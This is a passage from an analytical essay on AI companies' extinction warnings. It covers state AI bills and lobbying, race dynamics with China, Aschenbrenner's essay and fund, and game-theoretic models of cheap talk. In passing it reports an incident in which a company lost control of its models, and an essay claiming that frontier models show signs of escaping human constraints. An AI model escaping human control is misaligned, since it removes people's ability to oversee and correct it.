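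The extinction headlines did make people more worried about extinction. Ratings of AI's capability to cause it rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction claim were right, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen in the same group. Compared with the control group, they changed as follows:

| Rating of immediate harms | First study | Second study | Third study |
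|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Five of the six changes are the opposite of what the distraction claim predicts, though only the +0.18 is statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi correct for the many hypotheses they tested. The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the second study, which narrowly misses significance after the same correction (P = 0.051). That result shouldn't be ignored, but Hoes and Gilardi asked the question again in the larger third study and found no fall. All three groups of readers, and the people who read nothing, rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

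These experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make the public indifferent to present harms, but they are little evidence about legislators. Survey participants can rate every danger highly without having to choose between them, while a legislature has limited hearings, staff and session time. A senator could care about biased hiring software as much as ever and still never have time for a bill on it. Legislators also hear from lobbyists for months, whereas the participants read five headlines once.

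The record of state legislatures gives the strong version of the claim little support. In September 2025 Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* reported that the main bill on catastrophic risk was only one of at least 20 AI bills that California legislators had advanced. Illinois banned AI therapy in 2025 and passed its catastrophic-risk law the next year. Catastrophic risk may still have displaced other work, since nobody knows what else these legislators would have done with the time. A better test would compare how legislatures divided their hearings and staff before and after the warnings of 2023, preferably in both places where the warnings got more attention and places where they got less.

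### Europe's AI Act

A major European law provided the first test of both suspicions. In 2022, before ChatGPT's release, OpenAI asked EU officials not to treat general-purpose models such as GPT-3 as high-risk in themselves. By the time TIME reported this in June 2023, Altman was touring the world and calling for regulation. OpenAI's request is hard to reconcile with the idea that it wanted a strict law as a barrier to competitors, but it fits the complaint that companies call for regulation while opposing specific rules.

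The EU AI Act that passed in 2024 still covered present uses such as hiring, credit and policing, so warnings about future AI don't seem to have distracted lawmakers from them. Fear of future AI also led lawmakers to add duties for the makers of general-purpose models, with extra ones for the most powerful models. The Commission's 2021 draft had none of these duties.

In August 2025, OpenAI announced that it would sign the code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act. A week later, it asked California to accept that signature in place of compliance with a state law.

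### California: one veto, one law and a change of mind

SB 1047 would have made developers liable for catastrophic harm caused by models that cost more than $100 million to train. Musk, the Center for AI Safety and prominent researchers supported the bill, while Meta and OpenAI opposed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Google and Microsoft sent letters criticising it, and Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against it as a threat to "Little Tech".

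Some people who had worked for these companies disagreed with them. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported that around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a statement supporting the bill. Most of them stood to gain much less from a regulatory barrier than their employers did.

Anthropic's position is harder to describe. It pressed for changes, and legislators amended the bill so that a company could be punished only if its model harmed the public (Fortune, 2024). Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic was "not certain of this" (Campus Technology, *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation*, 2024). Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, counted this as support. Fortune counted it as neither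 support nor opposition, and Amodei now calls the company's position ambivalent.

A company that wanted regulation to hold back competitors should have liked California's SB 1047, which would have put real obligations on anyone who tried to catch up by training a very expensive model. Anthropic instead helped to weaken the bill, then gave it lukewarm approval. It may have been giving sound advice about a clumsy bill, or it may have been reluctant, as companies ordinarily are, to accept rules it would have to obey. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

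Its successor, SB 53, became law a year later. It requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Legislators had already dropped the liability rule, and they removed a requirement for third-party audits shortly before the final votes. Transformer reported that industry lobbyists still complained, mostly in private, about paperwork, trade secrets and laws that differ from state to state.

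The rule about who must comply changed in favour of small companies. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a committee added a revenue threshold of $100 million "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". The final law set it at $500 million. Amodei says that Anthropic supported the exemption and proposed an early version of it. He told KQED that the company didn't want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of stifling competition". Whichever reason mattered more, the exemption removed the main way the law could have hurt start-ups.

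SB 53 nevertheless required little change from Anthropic. Anthropic's endorsement said the requirements "would formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed, and named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as having similar approaches. It did not name Meta or xAI. If the law raised any competitors' costs, they were probably those of large companies that had done less about safety, but a sincere supporter would also want those companies to do more.

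OpenAI tried to soften SB 53. Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant with California's rules if it signed the European code or made a safety agreement with a US federal agency. A company could then have met the state's legal requirements through a voluntary agreement it had helped negotiate. Lehane also asked for small developers to be exempt from rules that "larger companies are in a better position to bear", so OpenAI evidently understood that fixed compliance costs weigh more heavily on small companies.

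A year later, OpenAI reversed course. In August 2026, weeks after the swarm incident at Hugging Face, it asked California to make SB 53 stricter. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that OpenAI wanted the law to require stronger security and monitoring of models during training and testing. OpenAI had just introduced such measures itself and said they had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It had also paused part of its training for two weeks.

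Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposal could create a moat, because younger companies would need more staff, technology and committees. He also thought the protections might be necessary. The moat would depend on the revenue threshold. As long as SB 53 applies only above $500 million, the new duties would fall on companies like Anthropic, Google and Meta, and on start-ups only once they had grown considerably.

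OpenAI's request fits the theory of raising rivals' costs better than anything Anthropic did on SB 53, because OpenAI had already paid for the new safeguards and wanted its competitors to pay too. But a company that had just lost control of its models might want the same rule because it had learned from the experience, or because it needed to look responsible. In September, according to Nair (2026), OpenAI endorsed four more California bills, on independent risk assessments, standards for AI auditors, child safety and biological threats. Endorsing the child-safety bill would be odd if OpenAI were using warnings of catastrophe to distract from present harms.

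### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act also covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. In Munis (2026), *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, OpenAI cites its work with legislators in New York and California as proof that it supports safety laws. This claim overstates its support in California, given how the company lobbied on SB 53.

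In Illinois, OpenAI backed SB 3444, a bill that would have protected frontier developers from liability for the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or for more than $1 billion in property damage. The protection would have covered cases where AI helped someone make a biological or nuclear weapon. To qualify, a developer had to publish safety reports and not cause the harm "intentionally or recklessly", in the words of the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026). Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, told Munis that this was a very weak requirement for near-total protection.

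Anthropic opposed SB 3444, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card", and supported SB 3261, which combined reporting of catastrophic risks with liability for harm to children. So two companies whose leaders had signed the same statement on extinction wanted opposite laws about the disasters the statement mentions.

In supporting SB 3444, OpenAI sought a favourable rule that would have lowered its own costs without raising anyone else's, so the bill had little to do with moats. A company that takes extinction seriously might still want protection from lawsuits, since they couldn't help anyone after extinction, but the bill covered much smaller disasters, after which courts would still be open and victims would still need money. OpenAI said it favoured the bill's approach because it reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology.

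The law that passed was SB 315, and both companies supported it. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reports that the Illinois House passed it unanimously and only five senators voted against it. The law applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue and makes Illinois the first state to require annual outside audits. TechNet, a lobby group for technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgments without national standards. The audit requirement starts in 2028, a year after the rest of the law, according to Latham & Watkins (2026).

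Two details make SB 315 easier on the companies than it sounds. Auditors check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, so a developer with an undemanding framework can pass. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a group that helped to shape the bill, told Dougherty that a developer could do everything it had promised and still release something risky. The fines are also capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $3 million fine would be 0.6% of annual revenue for a company just above the threshold, but only about 0.005% for Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $65 billion a year by August 2026.

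### Washington and the campaign money

Many AI companies and investors would have preferred no state AI laws. In 2025 members of Congress tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, without replacing state laws with a federal one. Anthropic opposed this, and the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. According to Amodei, most of the industry was still pushing to override state regulation in early 2026.

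The companies also had a fallback in matching state laws. In April 2026 OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told Illinois senators that such laws in Illinois, California and New York could create a "de facto national direction of travel". Legislators estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market. Large companies have a commercial reason to prefer one moderate standard to fifty different ones, and that reason explains OpenAI's support for SB 315 at least as well as fear or a wish to hurt competitors.

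At the federal level, Amodei supports pre-release tests that are stricter for frontier models than for others, which he says would hurt Anthropic and help challengers. He is right about the tests, but a general slowdown could still protect the leader's position if it applied equally to everyone. Sacks objects that companies would have to queue for approval. If every developer had to queue, the same delay would hurt small companies most, because they would have little money to live on while they waited, but a queue only for frontier developers would give small companies time to catch up.

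By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals for a federal regulator that could block dangerous models. None had become law, and none included what much of the industry had wanted most, an override of stronger state laws.

Companies and investors have also spent heavily on elections, on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a network of campaign groups that opposes strict AI laws, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its main funders include Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The network's first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a rival group that supports candidates who want safeguards on AI.

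This spending makes a joint industry plot to win strict regulation very unlikely, since the biggest sums went to the side that opposes it. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic alone, because a sincere company and a bootlegger would both fund candidates who favour regulation, and $20 million is only about 0.03% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its August rate.

### Who would have paid

If AI companies had been using fear to crush small competitors, they should have asked for laws that small competitors had to obey. The four main state measures look like this:

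| Measure | Who must comply | In favour | Against, or wanting less |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Musk; Anthropic, hesitantly, after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Andreessen Horowitz |
| SB 53 | Mainly developers with over $500 million in revenue | Anthropic | OpenAI at first; trade groups |
| RAISE Act | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | OpenAI, by its own account | Leading the Future |
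| SB 315 | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Anthropic, OpenAI | TechNet, over audits |

In each case the companies that asked for the law would have had to obey it, while nearly all start-ups would have been exempt. Andreessen and Sacks's version of the capture charge, in which large companies shut out small ones, therefore fits these laws badly. It also fits the wider industry badly. The Obsolete Newsletter surveyed the leaders of the most valuable technology companies in late 2024 and found that only Musk said explicitly that AI threatens humanity's existence. Most of the others played the danger down, and Google and Meta fought SB 1047. The newsletter recounts that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's head, tried in 2014 to persuade Musk to tone down his warnings, because he didn't want legislators to think that companies like his would do harm. Zuckerberg evidently expected fear of AI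 to lead to regulation he wouldn't like.

A milder version of the charge, which doesn't require a cartel, fits the evidence much better. Companies that sound worried get invited to help write the rules, and they then ask for rules they can easily follow. OpenAI warned of catastrophe while it sought easier compliance in Europe and California and a liability shield in Illinois. Anthropic supported laws that required roughly what it already did, and helped to remove the part of SB 1047 that would have allowed penalties before any harm occurred. Both companies back audits that measure them against standards they write themselves.

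The $500 million threshold could also become a barrier later. Publishing a framework probably costs much less than the $20 million in the example, but monitoring every training run could cost more, and a growing company would have to start paying just as it became a serious competitor. The accusation would be much stronger if a frontier company asked legislators to lower the threshold. Amodei says Anthropic objected that the threshold in SB 1047 was too low.

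## How warnings can lead governments to speed up

A government that hears that AI could overwhelm humanity may try to restrain the technology, but it may also decide to build it faster. A technology that could defeat humanity could presumably defeat a rival's army, so whoever controlled it would hold decisive power. Some officials will want that power, and more will fear that another country will get it first.

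*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a dominance doctrine and an extinction doctrine. People who hold the dominance doctrine expect the first state or company with superintelligence to gain overwhelming power over everyone else, while people who hold the extinction doctrine expect humanity to lose control of superintelligence. The two groups largely agree on how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become, but disagree on whether its makers can control it. Someone who warns a government about extinction is therefore also giving it most of the argument for racing to build superintelligence.

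### Why half-believing a warning is dangerous

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reconstruct the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma between two countries. Each gets a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does. Only the order of the numbers matters to their argument, but the numbers help show what a warning changes.

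Suppose that whoever builds superintelligence loses control of it with probability *c*, and that both countries then get 0. Racing alone is now worth 4(1 − *c*), which beats the 3 from joint restraint only if *c* is below 25%. A government that puts *c* at 10% expects 3.6 from racing alone, so it races. A government that puts *c* at 50% expects 2, so it would rather hold back if its rival did the same. But if the rival races, holding back is worth 0 to that government and racing is worth 1, so it races too.

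A government has the strongest reason to race if it accepts a warning's claim that AI will be immensely powerful but doubts that anyone will lose control of AI. A government that believes the whole warning has a reason to seek an agreement, and one that dismisses all of it has no special reason to hurry.

### The letter to Roosevelt

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) describes a related problem he calls an attention hazard, the risk of drawing attention to a potent idea, even one that is already public. Enemies have countless possible ways to do harm, and a warning can help them choose one. If a country talks mostly about defending itself against viruses, for example, its enemies learn that viruses are a promising weapon. Bostrom thought studying existential risks might do more harm than good, though he hoped that on balance it would reduce them.

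Keeping quiet can backfire too, because secrecy suggests there is something worth hiding. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin, urging him to start a Soviet bomb project.

The Americans had begun to take an interest after a warning from the physicist Leo Szilard, who feared a German atomic bomb. In August 1939 he arranged for Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt. The letter said that a chain reaction in uranium might lead to extremely powerful bombs, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. It asked the government to secure a supply of uranium and help speed up the research.

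Szilard was almost certainly sincere. He had urged other physicists to keep their results secret, and in 1945 he organised a petition against using the bomb on Japan without first giving the country a chance to surrender. The warning was right that such bombs were possible, and it helped to start the programme that built the first ones. But Germany never came close to building the bomb he feared, and Einstein later said he would have done nothing if he had known this.

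Einstein's 1939 letter to Roosevelt is an imperfect precedent for AI. Einstein asked for faster work, whereas Amodei asked for a slower pace in his 2026 essays. The letter also had little immediate effect. Roosevelt set up a committee, which began with $6,000 for experiments. The programme grew large only after British scientists concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible and after the United States entered the war. The letter probably helped the Americans start earlier, but they might well have built the bomb without it.

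### The story of a race with China

Since 2017, American officials and companies have talked about AI as a race with China. *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) considers the risks of such talk separately from the risks of an actual race. Both the talk and an actual race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the story of China racing America to superintelligence and lasting dominance is mostly untrue. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his claim that this narrative "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and his co-authors think some of these people believe the story, while others may be deliberately inflating the threat.

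Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, based on research with Ó hÉigeartaigh, collects evidence for this view. China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread AI through industry and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The Chinese government has not gathered the country's computing power into one place, as a serious national AGI project would require. Some Chinese companies say they are pursuing AGI, but they have much less money than their American rivals. Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion, including its share sale, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. This is good evidence of the Chinese government's public plans, but it can't rule out a secret programme or a change of mind.

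OpenAI has also invoked competition with China when asking the US government for money and favorable policies. In 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". In its 2025 proposals for the US government's AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and in every policy request, including one for looser copyright rules.

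These are mostly warnings about China rather than about AI. Andreessen and Meta, who play down the danger of extinction, have used China to argue against regulation. The danger of AI itself entered the story during the Biden administration, according to Transformer. After ChatGPT came out, senior officials increasingly worried that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that the first country to build it would dominate permanently. Several people who shaped this thinking came from institutions that worked on catastrophic risks. The main funder of such work, Open Philanthropy, supported the think tanks RAND and CSET and placed AI fellows in Congress and federal agencies. (It is also Transformer's own main funder.)

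Export controls on advanced chips, which Biden's officials introduced in October 2022 and later tightened, are the policy that best fits this thinking. These controls slow AI down in China, but they can also speed it up by persuading Chinese leaders that China is in a race and must make its own chips.

Rivals might react to an American lead even if the dominance doctrine is false. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, doubt that AI would let one country overpower all the others, since AI would have to make nuclear retaliation tolerable to that country. But they argue that if other governments believed AI might do this, they could take extreme action to prevent it, or develop AI recklessly to keep up. Private companies' statements matter too. When DeepMind's AlphaGo program reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers linked it to American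 state power. They might make the same link if an American company warned about its own model.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's case for racing

In a single essay, Leopold Aschenbrenner warned that people might lose control of AI and urged the United States to build it first. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak. According to The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*, he said he had only shared a largely harmless document with three outside researchers and had earlier pointed out gaps in the company's security.

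Later that year he published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that calls control of much smarter AI "an unsolved technical problem" and says failure "could easily be catastrophic". Its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* adds that superintelligence will bring "a decisive economic and military advantage". He called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and power, tight security at the AI companies, and an American effort to stay ahead of China. He expected the government to be running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

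Aschenbrenner recommended racing, but he also argued that a country with a healthy lead could give up part of it to work on safety. If the United States were a year ahead, it could spend six months making its AI controllable and still finish first. Once it was clearly going to win, it could offer China a share of the benefits in return for accepting safety rules. This is a national version of the safer-builder argument, and it has the same weakness, since a rival that speeds up takes away the time the lead was supposed to provide.

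*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that such a race defeats its own purpose. It accepts for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. China would then have as much reason to fear American superintelligence as America has to fear China's. If Chinese spies could steal the work, the American lead would shrink, and if they couldn't, China might attack the data centres before the project was finished.

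Three things could keep China from attacking:

- It doesn't understand what superintelligence would mean, in which case it isn't racing and the United States has no reason to.
- It doesn't know how far the American project has got, which is unlikely for something that needs so much power and so many chips.
- It thinks it has a good chance of winning, which means the race is close and nobody has time to spare for safety.

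The third point is the most damaging to Aschenbrenner's plan, because the lead that is supposed to make safety possible would also provoke an attack. Katzke and Futerman add two more dangers. Gaining an advantage over every other military requires AI to improve extremely quickly, and people are most likely to lose control of it while it is improving that fast. Even if the Americans kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over other Americans, which would make a coup more likely and undermine the democracy the race was meant to protect.

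For these reasons they describe the situation as a trust dilemma, which is another name for the assurance game in which companies may find themselves. In their example, two states get 10 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let *p* be the chance, in one state's opinion, that the other will hold back. Holding back is worth 10*p*, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so the state should hold back if

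> *p* > 1/9

An 11% chance that the rival will hold back is enough for a state to hold back too. With the earlier payoffs and *c* at 50%, the same calculation requires *p*, the chance that the rival will hold back, to be above 50%. A state needs less trust in its rival when it has more to lose from a race. Race rhetoric is harmful because it lowers *p*. If the threshold is 50%, a government that would have held back when *p* was 60% will race when it falls to 40%, and its rival, seeing this, lowers its own estimate too.

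This argument works only against people who expect superintelligence to bring sudden dominance. Someone who expects AI to spread through the economy gradually, as electricity did, can want the United States to lead without believing that the leader could disarm everyone else. Katzke and Futerman concede that this gradual view was still dominant in American politics in 2024. Rendall and colleagues object to Aschenbrenner's plan on more practical grounds. The plan assumes that the government would use its lead to work on safety, but in their view the Trump administration has shown little concern about keeping superintelligence under control.

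The essay's effect on policy is unclear. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that it was reportedly influential in American policy circles. In November 2024, five months after it came out, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. But by then many people, including Altman and Amodei, were making similar arguments.

### The fund that followed the essay

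Aschenbrenner also started a hedge fund in 2024 and named it after the essay. The fund mostly bought shares in energy, chip and data-centre companies, which would profit from the build-out he had called for. It managed $1.5 billion by October 2025, according to Goldman's 2025 profile of him in Fortune. At its peak in 2026 it had $45 billion in assets and eight employees.

The fund had borrowed heavily to increase its returns. When AI shares fell in July 2026, its lenders demanded more collateral, and it had to sell a large part of its shares to the investment firm Citadel. Its assets fell to about $10 billion, according to NDTV's *He Was Called The "Nostradamus" Of AI, Then His Fund Lost Billions*. The fund gained 439% in the first half of the year and lost 65% in the third quarter. It was still up 88.5% for the year at the end of September, before AI shares fell again in October, according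 to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026).

Anthropic was the fund's largest private investment before the company's share sale. In November, Aschenbrenner was exploring ways to rebuild the fund, again with borrowed money, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* (2026).

Aschenbrenner's fund is strong evidence that he believed his forecast of fast growth, because he staked his career on it. The fund is weak evidence of whether he believed his warning about losing control, since no investment would pay out if losing control ended the world. He also now earns more if governments and companies keep building AI, so his later opinions about racing deserve more suspicion than his 2024 essay.

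### What governments did in 2026

In the United States, the warnings of 2026 mostly led to controls on releasing AI. If warnings make governments race, they should have led to new programmes to build it faster. In June, after Mythos had prompted the Federal Reserve chair to warn banks, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release.

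The order stated that it created no licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice.

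Trump was much less receptive to Amodei's proposal for pacing, and within two days of the September essay he was playing down calls for a slowdown. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisting that America was ahead of China and would stay there. A government that accepts that AI is powerful but doubts that anyone will lose control of it behaves roughly this way.

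On 29 September, however, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter, an order signed the same day directed federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence", the term people use for the most feared kind of AI.

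Chinese institutions also responded by talking about safety. On 3 November, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. That month Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

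| Response in 2026 | Sped AI up or restrained it? |
|---|---|
| Federal Reserve chair's warning to banks about Mythos | Possibly both: it urged caution but gave banks a reason to buy AI for defence |
| June executive order | Restrained it slightly, through early government access |
| Forced withdrawal of two Anthropic models | Restrained it, for less than three weeks |
| Trump's rejection of pacing | Sped it up, by giving political support to staying ahead |
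| White House Accord | Both: it added safety checks and gave the companies the president's approval |
| Chinese plans for AI legislation | Would restrain it, if China carries them out |
| Qiushi essay | Neither so far |

On this record, the warnings of 2026 led to more restraint than acceleration, though the restraint was weak. The American measures mainly affected when and how companies could release models, and a company that has to withdraw a model can keep training the next one. The record also leaves out anything secret, which often includes military programmes. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about its framework for testing models.

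The Qiushi essay matters because it could change *p*. If Chinese leaders say in their party journal that AI could threaten human survival, American officials have more reason to think China might hold back. But they could also dismiss the essay as an attempt to slow America down. In spring 2026 the head of an advocacy group funded by Meta described Chinese warnings about data centres as propaganda, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting another country set the global standard. At about the same time, the two governments were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading for the Americans.

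### Would governments have raced anyway?

Governments have plenty of reasons to want better AI apart from warnings about extinction. AI promises economic growth and better weapons, and no country wants to depend on a rival for either. American alarm about China began in 2017, when the Chinese government announced that it wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030. The Pentagon requested roughly $800 million for AI in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and $1.8 billion in 2024.

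The best evidence for this reply is the Trump administration. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Yet the administration's 2025 AI plan begins by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance. For Sacks, winning meant that the world ran on American technology. People who rejected the warnings still wanted to race, so the warnings can't be the main reason for racing.

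But the two administrations raced differently. Biden's officials feared that China would reach AGI first and tried to keep advanced chips away from it. Trump's officials allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that the United States has not consistently been racing. Belief in the warnings may therefore affect how a government races more than whether it does.

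A fair test would compare how governments react to similar advances with and without a warning. The closest pair so far is DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 and Mythos in April 2026. R1 came from a Chinese company and alarmed Americans mainly because it was so capable, and they responded with calls for less regulation. Mythos came from an American company with a warning, and the government moved towards more control. If warnings were driving the race, we would expect the opposite. But the models also came from different countries and differed in their hacking ability, and either difference could explain the contrast.

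Researchers could separate these influences by giving each official one of four briefings about a new model. All four would describe the same abilities, but two would identify the model as American and two as Chinese. One of each pair would also include a warning that people might lose control of such systems. The officials would then say how much they would spend on building AI faster and whether they would support a joint slowdown. If the warning raised spending, that would show that warnings can lead governments to speed up. If only the Chinese label raised it, governments would be racing because of their rivals, and the people who warn about AI would deserve much less of the blame.

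## When a warning from an interested party carries information

An AI company that warns officials, investors and voters about AI risk knows more than they do and may gain if they believe it. Economists have studied this kind of situation since the 1970s and have worked out how much listeners can learn from what such a speaker says, and when the speaker's actions are better evidence.

### Why an honest alarm becomes coarse

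A message is cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and is not bound by it. Most public warnings about AI come close to this. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much cheap talk can convey when the sender and the listener want somewhat different things.

To apply their standard example to AI, suppose the sender is an AI company and the listener is a government. The danger from AI, θ, ranges from 0 (none) to 1 (the worst possible). The company knows θ, but the government knows only that every value is equally likely. The government chooses how strongly to respond, and its ideal response is θ. The company's ideal response is θ + *b*, where *b* is its bias. It might have this bias because a stronger response would bring it money or favourable rules. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual response and its own ideal.

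A company with a *b* of 0.1 can't credibly report the exact value of θ. If the government believed its reports, the company would report 0.6 when the truth was 0.5. Knowing this, the government would subtract 0.1, so the company would add more, and the government would learn nothing from exact figures. Only a few broad messages can be credible, each covering a range of θ.

Suppose there are two messages, "low" and "high", and the company switches from one to the other at a point *t*. A government that hears "low" knows only that θ is between 0 and *t*, so it responds at the midpoint, *t*/2. If it hears "high", it responds at (1 + *t*)/2. When θ is exactly *t*, the company must be indifferent between the two messages, so its ideal response has to be halfway between those two responses:

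> *t* + *b* = ½ × [*t*/2 + (1 + *t*)/2], which gives *t* = ½ − 2*b*

With a *b* of 0.1, the switch comes at 0.3, and the government responds at either 0.15 or 0.65. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) gives the same figures. A company that knows the danger to be 0.35 sends the same message as one that knows it to be 0.95, so the government responds to both at 0.65. The company facing a danger of 0.95 is telling the truth, but the other company would also use any message that it could send to show how bad things are.

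When *b* reaches ¼, *t* falls to 0 and no room is left for a "low" message. The government then learns nothing and responds at 0.5 whatever the company says.

More than two messages are possible only if the bias is smaller. Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides, derives the general rule, which for a sender biased upwards makes each range 4*b* longer than the one below it. With a *b* of 0.1, the second and third of three ranges would have to be at least 0.4 and 0.8 long, which is already more than the whole scale. The rule gives these limits:

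| Bias (*b*) | Most messages possible | Dangers covered by the strongest alarm | Reduction in the government's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.47 to 1 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 to 1 | 63% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 to 1 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0% |

A company that wants more alarm can therefore give fairly precise reassurance but only vague warnings. The reverse is true of a company that wants less alarm, for instance because it fears a ban. Public fear can bring AI companies publicity and helpful rules but also hostile ones, so outsiders often don't know which way to correct for bias. Blume and colleagues describe a 2003 model by Morgan and Stocken in which the listener is unsure of the sender's bias, and an unbiased sender can reveal the exact state only when it is low enough. If the state is the level of AI risk, honest people lose some of their ability to raise an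 alarm because others might be exaggerating.

The cutoff of ¼ depends on the details of the example. Blume and colleagues show that if messages occasionally get garbled, some information can get through until *b* reaches ½. They also describe models in which lying makes the sender worse off. In some cases, senders can then reveal the exact truth, though they exaggerate and listeners learn to correct for the exaggeration.

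Cheap talk works much better when people share a goal. In another of Dean's examples, villagers can hunt successfully only if all of them go, and each privately knows whether a successful hunt would be worth the effort. Without talking, nobody goes. If they first announce "yes" or "no", everyone who thinks the hunt is worth it says yes, and they all hunt if everyone has said yes. Calls for a joint slowdown in AI can help companies in the same way if each would slow down once it expected the others to. But unlike a villager, who gains nothing when another hunts in vain, an AI company may gain when a rival slows down alone, which would give it a reason to say yes and keep racing.

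Dean also notes that cheap talk always has an equilibrium in which the listener ignores everything. If the public decides that all warnings about AI are marketing, companies have no reason to choose their words carefully, and the public is then right to ignore the warnings.

### What an act has to cost

Actions can separate sincere speakers from strategic ones when words can't. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains how, using education as an example. Employers can't see how productive an applicant is, and they pay 2 to people they think are productive and 1 to everyone else. A unit of education costs a productive worker 0.5 and a less productive worker 1. If employers pay the higher wage only to people with 1.5 units, a productive worker spends 0.75 to gain 1, but a less productive worker would have to spend 1.5 for the same gain. So only productive workers get the education, which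 reveals their productivity even if it teaches them nothing.

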